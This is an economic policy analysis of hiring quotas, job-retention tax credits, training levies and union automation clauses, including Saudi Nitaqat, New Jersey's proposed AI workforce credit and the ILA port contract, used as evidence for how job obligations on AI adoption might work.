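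Job obligations on AI would also be harder to administer. A Hungarian firm must show a certificate for each disabled employee, so Krekó and Telegdy think few firms cheat. The levy depends on the firm's total staff and its number of certified staff, both of which it reports to the tax authority. Some countries base hiring quotas for their whole private sector on nationality, which is similarly easy to document.

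Nobody certifies that AI has displaced a job, and the firm that would owe the charge knows the most about why the job was lost. A firm could also claim that it created jobs in response to the rule when it had already planned to fill them. In Chile, relabelling accounted for a third of the measured increase even though an official body decided who was disabled. Firms that could decide for themselves which jobs were new would probably relabel more.

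A headcount floor would avoid much of this difficulty, because the authority would only have to count staff, as the Hungarian tax authority does, and would not need to know why any particular job had disappeared.

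## What happens when a hiring quota covers a whole private sector?

All six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of oil-exporting Arab states, require private firms to employ citizens as well as foreign workers. These quotas are much higher than the disability quotas. A Saudi insurer may have to fill a fifth of its jobs with citizens, whereas Hungary's disability quota covers a twentieth. Saudi Arabia has enforced its quotas strictly since 2011. Most of the firms that survived complied, but thousands of others closed, and private employment grew far more slowly than it would have otherwise.

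The Gulf quotas are relevant to AI because they restrict a cheaper alternative to the workers the government wants firms to hire. In 2011, foreigners held 90% of Saudi private-sector jobs outside the oil industry (Peck 2017, *Can Hiring Quotas Work?*). The median Saudi in the private sector earned 3.3 times as much as the median foreigner (Cortés, Kasoolu and Pan 2021, *Labor Market Nationalization Policies and Exporting Firm Outcomes*). A firm could keep its foreign staff only if it also employed enough Saudis, much as a job obligation would let a firm use AI only if it also employed enough people.

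### How the Saudi programme works

Saudi law has required firms to hire citizens since 1969, when it said citizens must make up at least 75% of a firm's staff. The authorities did little to enforce this quota or the lower ones that followed, according to *The Quest for Increased Saudization* (Lopesciolo, Muhaj and Pan, 2021). In 2011, unemployment was 40% among Saudis aged 20 to 25, and uprisings were spreading across the Arab world. That year the government replaced a uniform 30% target with a programme called Nitaqat, Arabic for "bands".

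The labour ministry first sorted firms into 41 industries and several size groups, leaving out those with fewer than ten staff. It then set a quota for each combination of industry and size, based on the shares of Saudis that firms in that group already employed. The ministry meant slightly less than half of firms to meet their quota at the start, but only about 16% did. Each firm's share of Saudis put it in one of four colour bands, which determined its access to foreign workers. The bands for a construction firm with 50 to 499 staff show how this worked:

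| Band | Share of Saudis | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Under 2% | No new visas, and no renewals from November 2011 |
| Yellow | 2–6% | Few new visas, and no renewals from February 2012 |
| Green | 6–28% | Normal visa service, and the right to recruit foreign staff from red and yellow firms |
| Platinum | 28% or more | Unrestricted approval of new visas |

Suppose such a firm employed 5 Saudis and 95 foreigners. Its 5% Saudi share would put it in the yellow band. It could reach the green band by hiring two more Saudis or by cutting 17 foreign workers. A quota set as a share of staff therefore lets a firm comply by shrinking.

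The ministry updated its figures every week, counting Saudis from social security records and foreigners from visa records. It used a 13-week average so that firms couldn't qualify by hiring Saudis for a few days. A disabled Saudi counted as four workers and a former prisoner as two.

Under Nitaqat, firms could not pay a levy instead of hiring. A firm that stayed in the red band lost its foreign workers as their visas ran out, and those workers could move to a green or platinum firm without their employer's consent. Peck reports that the ministry meant to make it prohibitively difficult for red firms to stay in business.

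### The effect on jobs and firms

Peck used the ministry's records of about 117,000 firms with ten or more staff, from July 2011 to October 2012. Peck applied a regression kink design, which here means looking for a change at the quota in the slope relating closures to a firm's share of Saudis. A firm above its quota did not need to raise that share, while a firm one percentage point below had to raise it by one point and a firm five points below by five. Looking for a sudden jump in closures at the quota would not have worked, because a firm just below it had to change almost nothing. If closures are about equally common among all firms above the quota but rise steadily with a firm's distance below it, the quota is the likely cause.

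Closures followed this pattern. Among green firms, which began above the quota, between 15% and 20% left the data regardless of how far above it they were. Among firms that began below the quota, the exit rate rose with their distance from it. Peck's main estimate is that each required point raised the exit rate by 22 percentage points for firms close to the quota. Other versions of the calculation range from 7 to 52, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Firms near the quota hired about 0.24 Saudis for each one they needed, which is no better than the response to some disability levies.

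The kink design measures the effect only on firms near their quotas. To estimate the effect on all the firms that existed when Nitaqat began, Peck used difference-in-differences, comparing red and yellow firms with green firms in the same industry and size group that were just above their quotas.

| Effect on existing firms over 16 months | Estimate | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi workers | +63,000 | −57,000 to +184,000 |
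| Foreign workers | −934,000 | −1,143,000 to −724,000 |
| All workers | −948,000 | −1,204,000 to −693,000 |
| Number of firms | −11,000 | −12,000 to −9,000 |

Peck estimated each row separately, so the first two do not add up exactly to the third. The harms are more certain than the benefit, because the range for Saudi workers includes zero, while even the smallest plausible loss of total employment is close to 700,000 jobs. The closures raised the exit rate of firms from 19% to 28%.

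The loss of 948,000 jobs is measured against what would have happened without the quotas. Private employment did not fall. Once new firms are included, employment at the firms Nitaqat covered grew by about 750,000, but Peck estimates it would have grown by 1.6 million without the quotas. New firms also employed more Saudis than they would have otherwise, which brings the total gain to 93,000 Saudi jobs. Overall, the private sector had about nine fewer jobs for each Saudi job it gained.

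The ministry claimed that Nitaqat had created 250,000 jobs for Saudis in its first year. Peck gets a similar figure, 258,000, when the comparison group includes every green firm. But green firms with more Saudis than their quota required were losing them, apparently to firms that had too few. Allowing for this cuts the estimate to 63,000. Authorities could similarly overstate the jobs created by a job-matching rule for AI if they counted the people a firm hired without checking whether another firm had lost them.

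Some of the damage came from how quickly the government introduced the quotas. Red firms faced full sanctions 25 weeks after the launch and yellow firms after 38 weeks, and Peck expects that a slower start would have caused fewer closures. The type of sanction also mattered. Firms seem to have lost foreign workers mainly because they couldn't renew visas, not because they dismissed people to improve their ratio.

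### Exporters and the dispute over closures

Cortés and colleagues studied about 1,100 exporters, which tend to be larger and more productive than other firms. They compared those below their quotas with those above over one year. Firms below their quotas raised their Saudi employment about 35% and cut their foreign employment about 15%, so their total workforce shrank by 6–7%. Their wage bills still rose 9%, because Saudis cost more. The new Saudi employees were mostly low-skilled, and the average Saudi wage at these firms fell about 4%.

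The firms below their quotas were also 7 percentage points more likely to stop exporting. Those that kept exporting sold 11–13% less abroad, although this estimate is imprecise and shrinks when the comparison leaves out platinum firms. The gap in foreign employment widened until 2015, but by then the government had introduced a charge on foreign workers, so Nitaqat may not explain all of it.

Exporters hired more Saudis than other firms did, and their wage bills rose less, even though they presumably found it harder to pass their costs on to customers.

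Among firms that did not export, Cortés and colleagues found job losses similar to Peck's but a much smaller effect on closures. Being below the quota raised the exit rate by about 0.9 percentage points over a year, whereas Peck found an increase of nearly 12 points for red firms over 16 months. The extra four months can't explain such a large difference. Cortés and colleagues had data on about 64,000 non-exporting firms with at least ten staff, little more than half the number in Peck's study, and the firms they could not match to other records may have been the most likely to close.

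Peck's figure of 11,000 closures may also include firms that merged, registered again under another name or fell below ten staff. Peck found no cluster of firms just below ten staff, which suggests that few shrank to escape the quota. The figure is still much less certain than the finding that firms employed fewer people.

Lopesciolo and colleagues followed the programme to 2017 and found that most of the gains in Saudi employment came in its first phase, before the government tightened the quotas. Later, Saudis moved increasingly into low-wage industries and their share of well-paid jobs fell. Firms that had employed a high share of Saudis before 2011 reduced that share on average.

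### The cost of a first hire

About 80,000 of the firms in Peck's data had no Saudi employees when Nitaqat began, and these firms account for the rise in closures. Among firms that already employed at least one Saudi, being further below the quota did not significantly raise the closure rate. This suggests that the first Saudi employee cost a firm much more than the next.

Saudi firms faced one such cost when they first hired women. Rules required a firm that employed both men and women to provide separate workstations, a separate entrance and a private place for women to pray and rest. A firm had to pay for most of this whether it hired one woman or twenty. Miller, Peck and Seflek (2022), in *Missing Women, Integration Costs, And Big Push Policies*, found that these costs had kept most firms from hiring any women, and that Nitaqat led many of them to start doing so.

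In January 2009, 73% of firms with at least five Saudi employees had no Saudi women among them. Given the jobs these firms offered, chance alone would have left 43% with none. After Saudi Arabia introduced its hiring quota, Nitaqat, firms below their quotas needed to hire more Saudis, which spread the fixed cost of employing women over more people. The share of these firms that employed women rose by 11 percentage points more than the share of firms above their quotas that did. Women grew from 10% of Saudi private-sector workers in 2011 to 27% in 2015, although other policies, such as reserving some shop jobs for women, also contributed.

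Miller and colleagues suggest that a temporary quota could have a lasting effect where the main obstacle to hiring is a one-time cost. In Hungary, by contrast, the extra employment of disabled workers disappeared at firms the levy no longer covered. A job obligation on AI would usually let firms hire anyone, so it would rarely involve such a cost. It might therefore cause fewer firms to close than Nitaqat did, but there would be less reason to expect the jobs to outlast the rule.

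### Jobs that exist only on the records

Linked records can show that a firm has registered a citizen and reported a wage, but not that the person does any work. Cortés and colleagues cite a survey in which most Saudi employers admitted hiring citizens only to fill quotas. To see whether sham jobs became more common, Miller and colleagues checked social security records for signs of a real career: whether newly registered workers changed employer or occupation, got a raise or earned more than the minimum within two years. About 58% of men and 47% of women did, and these shares changed little after Nitaqat began. The test therefore gives no sign that sham jobs became more common, but it can't show how many there were, because a worker with none of these signs may have been doing real work in the same job at the same pay.

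The Saudi government has repeatedly tightened its rules on which jobs count towards its hiring quota. From 2013, a Saudi had to earn at least 3,000 riyals a month to count fully. By 2026 the threshold was 4,000 riyals, or about $1,060, and an employee who earned less counted as half an employee, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat 2026 Update* (2026). Firms must also record contracts on a government platform, and separate quotas cover 269 occupations. A pay threshold makes sham jobs more expensive, but it also raises the cost of hiring people for real jobs when their work is worth less than the threshold.

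In the United Arab Emirates, private firms with 50 or more staff had to raise their employment of citizens by 1% by 30 June 2026 or pay a monthly charge for each unfilled place, according to Ahmed, in *MoHRE warns UAE firms ahead of Emiratisation deadline*. The same target applies every six months, for a total of 2% of skilled posts a year. The charge began at 6,000 dirhams a month per place, and the monthly rate was due to rise by 1,000 dirhams each year. The starting rate came to about $19,600 a year per place, nearly twice the top rate in Mississippi's AI bill.

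Firms that comply can also get wage support, lower fees and priority for government contracts. A sham job can therefore save a firm the charge and bring in a subsidy. The labour ministry, MoHRE (2025), describes contracts that have all the formal elements of employment but no real working relationship. It looks for these contracts through inspections, digital monitoring and reports from the public.

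MoHRE detected 405 fake Emiratisation cases in the first half of 2025. It found 377, at 266 firms, in the first half of 2026, according to *UAE cracks down on 377 fake Emiratisation cases* (Al Amir, 2026). *UAE cracks down on fake Emiratisation* (Khalil, 2026) reports that violations fell by 358, or 34.5%, in 2025, which implies about 1,040 in 2024 and 680 in 2025.

More than 150,000 citizens worked in the Emirati private sector in mid-2025, so the 405 detected cases amounted to fewer than three per thousand. The true rate could be higher, since the count excludes any sham jobs the ministry missed. Detected cases could have fallen because firms are creating fewer sham jobs or because they are hiding them better.

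In one case, a court fined a company 10 million dirhams for 113 fictitious posts, or about 88,000 dirhams per post. That is not much more than the original annual charge of 72,000 dirhams for an unfilled place. A fine of that size would deter few firms unless they expected to be caught.

### What changes when the alternative is AI

Saudi Arabia could enforce its quotas without waiting for inspectors because the government already had records of Saudi and foreign workers and controlled the visas that firms needed. Firms don't need a permit to start using an AI system, so a government has no similar record of its use and nothing to withhold automatically when a firm falls short. AI systems are also hard to count, since the same model could do the work of one clerk or a thousand. A required ratio of people to AI systems would be much harder to check than a ratio of Saudis to foreigners. A minimum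 headcount based on a firm's past payroll would need only the social security records, but a government would have to find another penalty.

Peck's estimate of lost jobs can't be applied directly to AI. Most of the missing jobs would have gone to foreign workers, and no worker loses a job just because a firm is barred from using a piece of software. The more useful result is that firms hired few Saudis in place of the foreigners. Existing firms employed 934,000 fewer foreigners than they would have without the quotas, but only 63,000 more Saudis. Firms that lost access to cheaper labour mostly did less business instead of hiring more expensive workers. Firms that lost access to AI might also do less business instead of hiring people to do the work.

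Firms would probably respond less drastically to an AI rule. Saudi firms had only a few months to find workers who were expensive and often hard to recruit. Most firms that might adopt AI still employ the people it would replace, and could comply with a headcount floor by keeping them. That advantage would fade as firms reorganised their work around AI. A firm that had relied on AI for most of its work from the start would be in much the same position as the Saudi firms that had never employed a Saudi.

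## Do firms deliver the jobs or training they promise in return for tax relief?

The Saudi programme punished firms that employed too few citizens. Several AI proposals would instead cut taxes for firms that keep, hire or train people. Firms usually meet such conditions, partly because governments set them low or relax them later. The harder problem is that much of the tax relief goes to jobs and training that firms would have provided anyway.

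### New Jersey's retention credit

The most detailed proposal is the New Jersey Legislature's *New Jersey Artificial Intelligence Workforce Transition Act* (2026), or A 5316. Assemblyman William Moen introduced it on 23 June, and it went to the Assembly's science, innovation and technology committee the same day. FastDemocracy's *A 5316* (2026) lists no later action. Bergeron's *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (2026) reports that Senator Andrew Zwicker was promoting the Senate version, S 4458, in late September.

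A company would qualify for the credit if it deployed an AI system during the year and kept its staff at or above a baseline, normally its headcount on the day the law took effect. It would have to submit payroll records and attest that it had used AI. The bill sets no minimum amount of AI use, so a firm with a single chatbot could qualify. The sections on the credit don't require the jobs to be in New Jersey either.

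The credit is $3,000 for each full-time equivalent employee "retained above the baseline headcount", up to $750,000 a year. Read literally, this rewards growth, not retention. A firm with 500 full-time staff on the starting date and 500 a year later would meet the condition but receive nothing. It would need 750 staff to get the maximum. But the bill's summary and MultiState describe the credit as a reward for maintaining headcount, so the sponsors may have meant to pay $3,000 for every worker a firm keeps. On that reading, a firm with 250 staff could claim the maximum without hiring anyone.

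The two headcounts also use different units. The baseline counts every employee as one, including part-timers, while the later count treats two half-time workers as one full-time equivalent. A shop with 100 full-time and 100 half-time staff would have a baseline of 200 but only 150 full-time equivalents, so it would fall short on the first day without dismissing anyone.

For a firm founded after the law took effect, the baseline would be the number of people it employed on the day it first deployed AI. This would benefit AI-native firms, which use AI for most of their work from the start. A firm with three employees that day could claim $3,000 a year for each of the next 250 people it hired, even if it took business from a competitor that employed thousands.

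The credit could not reduce a company's corporation tax below the statutory minimum, so a company with no profits would gain little. It would be available for five years, and the bill does not require a firm to repay the money if it later cuts staff. New Jersey's existing credit for AI businesses differs on both points. According to Thomson Reuters' *New Jersey creates new credit for AI businesses*, the state can take back all or part of the credit if a business breaks its agreement, and a business that can't use the whole credit can sell the rest for at least 85% of its face value.

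A 5316 is more generous to firms that train people. It would repay all the direct costs of retraining a firm's own staff, up to $1 million a year, if each worker had been there for at least a year and moved into a materially different role within 18 months. A firm that gave on-the-job training to an apprentice or to someone who had lost a job to AI could claim 30% of that person's wages for the first year, and another 10% if the trainee had been out of work for more than six months. For a $50,000 salary, the maximum would be $20,000.

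Other bills offer smaller rewards. LegiPlex's *Assembly Bill A4359* (2026) describes a New Jersey credit of up to $2,500 for employing someone who lost a job to automation, if the new job lasts at least seven months. Another New Jersey bill would pay half the wages of each apprentice in the AI industry, up to $5,000 (LegiPlex, *New Jersey Senate Bill S2860*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo has proposed tax credits for companies that train and hire workers to support the AI industry, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

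### Job targets in American incentive deals

American states and cities have long offered tax relief to firms that promise new jobs, usually under a contract that sets the number of jobs and a deadline. Some grant the relief only once the jobs exist, while others grant it first and rely on a repayment clause, often called a clawback, to recover the money if the firm falls short.

Wisconsin avoided paying for jobs that never appeared by requiring Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, to hire workers before it received tax credits. In 2017 the state offered the company about $3 billion for a factory complex that would employ up to 13,000 people, or roughly $230,000 per job. Foxconn missed its early hiring targets, and the state refused to pay the credits. In 2021 the two sides agreed on a smaller deal, worth up to $80 million for 1,454 jobs. However, local governments had already spent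 heavily on land and roads.

A firm can meet even a strictly enforced job target with jobs it would have created without the subsidy. Timothy Bartik, an economist who studies business incentives, reviewed the evidence in 2018 and estimated that a typical incentive changes the decision of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it. The others would have opened or expanded in the same place without the money.

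### Britain's regional investment grants

Small manufacturers in Britain responded much more strongly. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied Regional Selective Assistance, a programme that paid part of the cost of investment projects in poorer areas. European rules determined which areas could offer grants and how generous the grants could be. When those rules changed, some areas gained or lost support for reasons largely unrelated to how their firms were doing at the time, which gave the economists a fair comparison.

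Raising the maximum grant by ten percentage points of a project's cost increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10%. All of the increase came from small firms, while large firms accepted the grants without increasing their activity. The estimated cost in a 2012 version of the study was about $6,300 per job, which is very low for a policy of this kind.

The programme's design may have helped. Firms had to pay 65% of a project's cost themselves and show in advance how it would create jobs, according to What Works Growth's *Area based initiatives UK's Regional Selective Assistance RSA programme*. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, which made a subsidised factory less likely to take customers from nearby firms.

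New Jersey's credit has none of these safeguards. Most of the money would also go to large employers, because they have the most staff for AI to replace, and it would have no effect on them if they respond as large British firms did to the British programme. The British grants also helped firms to expand, whereas a retention credit has to give them a reason to keep people they no longer need.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

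The largest attempt to pay firms to keep their staff came during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 and 2021 the US government lent about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program, mostly to firms with fewer than 500 employees, and offered to forgive the loans of firms that kept people on. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes the conditions for forgiveness. A firm had to spend at least 60% of the loan on payroll and the rest on payroll or costs such as rent. It also had to keep its full-time equivalent headcount at the pre-crisis level and its wages at no less than 75% of their pre-crisis level. The firm could choose how long these conditions applied, from 8 to 24 weeks.

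The headcount condition had little force. A firm that had cut staff could still qualify for forgiveness if it restored its numbers by the end of 2020, or if it documented that lockdowns or similar measures had prevented a full return to business. Congress loosened the rules further in June 2020, after most firms had received their loans. By late 2021, borrowers had applied for forgiveness on 94% of the loans made in 2020, and the government had approved nearly all of the applications.

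Autor and colleagues measured the effect on jobs by comparing payroll records from firms just under the 500-employee limit with those from firms just over it. About a month after the programme began, employment had fallen roughly 4% less at the smaller firms, but the gap had disappeared by September. The effect was larger at firms with fewer than 50 staff, where employment five weeks after the loan came through was about 12% higher than it would have been without the money.

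Even at its peak, the programme saved roughly 4 to 12 jobs for every 100 that borrowers had before the pandemic. The $510 billion lent in 2020 preserved between 1.98 million and 3.0 million job-years (a job-year is one person employed for one year), at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. A companion study, *An Evaluation of the Paycheck Protection Program Using Administrative Payroll Microdata* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022), estimates that this cost was 3.4 to 5.2 times median earnings. According to *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*, only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to the firms' owners.

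The programme cost so much per job because nearly every small firm got a loan, whether or not it had been about to cut staff. In 2021 the government limited a further round of loans, worth about $200 billion, to firms that had lost revenue, but Autor and colleagues found no effect on employment, perhaps because the recovery was already under way.

Some of this reflects the emergency, since the government had only weeks to design the scheme. Autor and colleagues think stricter targeting would have delayed the money and made it less effective. A legislature writing a credit for AI has more time, but New Jersey's bill has the same basic weakness. Almost any employer could show that it used AI, just as almost any small firm could state in 2020 that the pandemic had affected it.

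### Germany's payroll rule for heirs

Germany asks for a longer commitment from people who inherit a business. Under rules passed in 2016, heirs to a firm with more than 15 staff can exempt 85% of its value from inheritance tax if the wages it pays over the next five years total at least four times its earlier annual payroll. They can exempt the whole value if wages over seven years reach seven times that payroll. Smaller firms have lower targets, and those with five or fewer staff have none.

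If a firm misses its target by a tenth, the heirs lose a tenth of the relief. This is more lenient than New Jersey's baseline, where a firm that fell one worker short would forfeit the entire credit. A proportional penalty still gives a struggling firm a reason to keep as many people as it can.

The target is low. A firm's total payroll over five years must be four times its old annual payroll, an average of 80% of the old level each year. The law calculates the old payroll as the average of the previous five years and does not adjust it for rising pay. If pay rose by 2% a year, a firm could employ over a quarter fewer people throughout the period and its heirs would still get the 85% relief.

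Before 2016, firms with up to 20 staff had no target. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected that exemption in 2014, pointing out that more than 90% of German firms were small enough to use it. Most heirs could therefore claim the relief without any commitment on jobs. It is hard to know how many jobs the rule has saved in larger firms, because the heirs of a healthy firm would meet the target without trying.

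A firm can't cheaply meet a payroll target with sham jobs, as it could a headcount target, because each minimum-wage post adds so little to the total. But a payroll target does little to protect clerks and other lower-paid staff from losing their jobs to AI. A firm that replaced ten clerks earning €40,000 each with four engineers earning €100,000 each would have the same payroll but six fewer jobs.

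### Levies that firms recover by training

Britain and France charge employers for training and reduce the cost for those that take on apprentices. In 2017 the UK introduced an Apprenticeship Levy of 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million, so a firm with a pay bill of £23 million owed £100,000 a year. Employers in England could spend the money on training apprentices, but at first they lost any they did not use within two years.

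The levy paid for training and assessment but not for wages, so a firm that hired a new apprentice had to pay another salary. If it made an existing employee an apprentice, it gave up almost nothing except some of that person's working time. Relabelling current staff as apprentices was therefore the cheapest way for firms to recover their levy money. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in 2019 that some employers had replaced graduate accountancy schemes and management courses with apprenticeships.

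The levy also did not increase the number of apprentices. The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from about 509,000 in 2015–16, the last full academic year before the levy, to about 376,000 in 2017–18. The levy was not the only cause, because the government also tightened apprenticeship standards over the same period.

Britain has since begun to replace the scheme with a Growth and Skills Levy, which can also pay for some shorter courses. In January 2026 the government ended funding for most new master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 or over, which should stop firms from using the levy to put experienced managers through expensive courses. But the shorter courses are easier to fit around an existing employee's job, so they could encourage firms to spend more of the levy on staff they already have.

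France charges firms with 250 or more staff extra if fewer than 5% of them are apprentices or trainees on similar contracts. For most of these firms, the charge is 0.4% of payroll when the share is below 1%. It drops to 0.2% at a share of 1%, 0.1% at 2% and 0.05% at 3%. A firm with 1,000 staff, a payroll of €40 million and nine apprentices would owe €160,000. Hiring a tenth apprentice would save it €80,000, but the next nine would save it nothing. A job-matching rule with similar steps would give firms a strong reason to reach each step, but no reason to hire more people unless they could reach the next one. French apprentices generally have to be under 30, which makes it harder to relabel experienced staff as apprentices.

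New Jersey's retraining credit would encourage firms to respond as British firms did to the UK levy, because it would cover the full cost of courses for existing employees. Workers would have to move into a different role, which is a stricter test than the levy had. But many firms already retrain and promote staff, so the state would also be paying for training that firms already provide.

### The cost of an additional job

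To find the cost of an additional job, divide the amount the government spends by the number of additional jobs, not by the number it rewards. For example, suppose three New Jersey firms each have a baseline of 200 full-time staff. Without the credit, one would grow to 240, one would stay the same, and one would use AI to shrink to 180. The credit leads the first two to hire four extra people each. On the literal reading of the bill, the result for one year is:

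| Firm | Staff without credit | Staff with credit | Credit paid | Additional jobs | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 240 | 244 | $132,000 | 4 | $33,000 |
| Steady | 200 | 204 | $12,000 | 4 | $3,000 |
| Shrinking | 180 | 180 | $0 | 0 | None created |
| All three | 620 | 628 | $144,000 | 8 | $18,000 |

The state pays for 48 jobs above the baselines, of which eight, or 17%, are additional. That share is invented, but it falls within Bartik's range of 2% to 25% for American incentives. Each additional job would cost the state $12,000 a year at 25% and $150,000 at 2%. The low end of the range seems more likely for large employers, given how large British employers behaved and that $3,000 is only 5% of the $60,000 a clerk costs.

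The result changes if the state pays $3,000 for every worker at a firm that stays at or above its baseline. The shrinking firm could earn $600,000 by keeping the 20 people it had planned to replace, and would keep them if automating their jobs saved less than $30,000 each. The three firms together would claim $1.94 million for 28 additional jobs, or about $69,000 per job. That is more than the clerk's whole cost, but unlike the cheaper version, this one would protect workers whom AI was about to replace.

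Both calculations leave out the taxes that the extra workers would pay and the unemployment benefits they would not claim, which would lower the net cost to the state. They also leave out any jobs lost at competitors, which would raise the cost of each additional job.

Even the more expensive version would fail if AI were cheap enough. In the earlier example, AI saved the firm $45,000 a year on each clerk. Automating 20 such jobs would save $900,000, so the firm would give up its $600,000 credit and let the clerks go. To change that decision, the state would have to pay more than $4,500 a year for each of the firm's 200 workers, including the 180 whose jobs were never at risk. The total would be more than $900,000, which exceeds the bill's $750,000 cap.

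## What happened where port employers had to add jobs in order to automate?

Port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts have a contract with the dockworkers' union that sets minimum staffing for new cranes and bans some machines altogether. This leaves them less freedom than a tax credit would, since a firm can turn down the credit and automate anyway. The contract, which runs until September 2030, is the closest existing case to a job-matching rule. It keeps people at the controls of new equipment, but it doesn't ensure that their jobs are additional, and there is no public count of the jobs it has created.

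### The terms of the 2025 contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) bargains for about 45,000 dockworkers at these ports. They struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% raise over six years, raising top hourly pay from $39 to $63 (Wiseman, 2025, *U.S. longshoremen have reached a tentative agreement with ports and shippers*). Disagreement over automation delayed the rest of the deal until January 2025. The two sides signed the contract on 11 March and filed it a week later (Federal Maritime Commission, *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*).

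Before the deal's text was public, Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported that employers would add one job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. These are yard cranes, which stack containers on land and can make some movements without human input.

The full contract between the union and the employers' group, USMX, has a different rule in its article on new technology. Yard cranes introduced after the signing need at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal serves trucks and ships at the same time. When it serves only ships, local negotiators set the number. Cranes already in use keep their existing staffing.

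Strictly, this is a staffing minimum, not a job-matching rule, because an employer can comply by moving an operator from an old crane to a new one without creating a job. Local agreements can add other jobs, and Labor Notes expected the new jobs in New Jersey to be in crane maintenance rather than operation.

The contract also bans equipment "devoid of human interaction" and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Before buying other new technology, an employer must tell the union how many people will work with it and what new work it will create. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree, and a joint committee then has 30 days to settle what remains. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days. The union can therefore delay a permitted machine by about six months before arbitration begins, but the arbitrator makes the final decision.

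The union can request an independent audit of any technology that has gone through this process. If the auditor finds a violation, the employer must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers. The dockworkers may also stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation. Over a full year, the penalty would come to $3.65 million, enough to employ about 28 operators full-time at $63 an hour. By comparison, Mississippi's AI bill set a maximum charge of $10,000 a year for each displaced job.

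### Why a job for every crane can still mean fewer jobs

At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, operators use video feeds to lift and place containers, so one person can cover several cranes, while a conventional yard has at least one operator for each crane. Semi-automated cranes can also rearrange containers overnight with little human involvement, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks Resume with Spotlight on Automation*.

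Suppose a yard with 20 conventional cranes needs 20 operators by day and ten at night, when they arrange containers for the next morning. With semi-automated cranes, the same cargo might need only five operators by day and two at night. The table compares the rule that Labor Notes reported with the one in the contract:

| Arrangement | Day operators | Night operators | Added maintenance jobs | Total |
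|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cranes | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Semi-automated, no job rule | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Semi-automated, one added job per crane | 5 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| Semi-automated, one operator per crane by day | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

Either rule would save most of the 30 jobs, but not all of them. Under the reported rule, 23 crane operators would lose their jobs, and the 20 new mechanic jobs might go to other people. Under the contract's rule, the night jobs would be at risk because the article on technology sets no staffing minimum for hours when cranes only rearrange stacks.

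Keeping one driver per crane can still reduce jobs if each crane moves more containers. Matt Leech, chief executive of the terminal operator Ports America, told a conference that the contract lets drivers run yard cranes from an office. Lloyd's List (2025) reports that this would keep one driver per crane but save time at shift changes. A terminal might then need fewer cranes and drivers for the same cargo.

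Growth could instead increase the number of jobs. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. If the yard in the example doubled both its cargo and its cranes, the contract's rule would require 44 jobs instead of 22. But some of the added cargo would probably come from other terminals, which might then need fewer people.

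### Crane orders and disputes since 2025

The largest known dispute concerns cranes that the Port of Virginia ordered before the contract existed. In May 2023 the port announced it would buy 36 automated stacking cranes for about $150 million, according to Progressive Railroading's *Virginia port to buy 36 automated stacking cranes* (2023). gCaptain reports that the port's automated technology had won approval under earlier contracts, and that deliveries of the cranes were due in mid-2025 and mid-2027.

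The union sued the Virginia Port Authority, claiming that the cranes at its Norfolk terminal violated the new contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in early 2026, mainly on technical grounds, and left the union free to refile (FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*). According to World Port Development (2026), the judge acknowledged the union's account that the port's operating company installed the cranes without consulting the union.

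Virginia bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, so the operating company, not the port authority, belongs to the employers' group. A job obligation on AI could face a similar problem if a parent company bought the system and a subsidiary employed the staff.

A joint committee of the union and employers also spent two days on a dispute in Virginia in late 2025. The International Longshoremen's Association's *2025 Year In Review* (2025) says the outcome was right for both sides but does not give its terms. Such disputes can be over minor questions. Cello Square describes an earlier arbitration at Bayonne over whether the union had jurisdiction over a button that truck drivers pressed to show they were in a safe place.

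The contract has not stopped terminals from investing. In August 2026 APM Terminals announced it was buying 34 electric yard cranes and 96 electric tractors for its terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey. More than 1,100 ILA members work there, according to Maritime Professional's *Maersk, PANYNJ Extend Lease for APM Terminals Elizabeth Until 2062*. The company promised training but did not say how many jobs the equipment would create. If the cranes replace older ones that already have operators, the staffing rule may not add any jobs.

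When the two sides signed the contract, they said it would allow technologies that "create more jobs", according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). They have not settled how to check this. In the contract, they "reaffirm their commitment" to a verifiable system for auditing jobs that technology creates, which suggests they had promised one before and not delivered it. An authority would find it much harder to count the jobs AI creates across thousands of firms.

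### The container royalty

Dockworkers' first major bargain over automation was about money. Shipping containers threatened their jobs because workers elsewhere could pack and unpack them. In November 1960, an arbitration board in New York set a charge on containers that people outside the union had loaded or unloaded away from the pier. The charge ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships with substantial space for containers. From October 1961, either side could ask for a new rate if containers' effect on employment had changed.

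The USMX contract still includes the $1 royalty, along with two more $1 royalties from 1971 and 1977. The 1971 royalty pays for health care, and the other two go to dockworkers as extra pay. With the contract's other tonnage charges, the standard total is $5.60 a ton.

The royalty resembles a token tax more than a job-matching rule. It depends on how much cargo moves by the new method, so payments grow as the technology spreads, and nobody has to show that a particular job disappeared. Employers used to keep half of the royalties above a tonnage limit. Labor Notes estimates that ending this practice could bring each worker at a busy port tens of thousands of dollars more a year.

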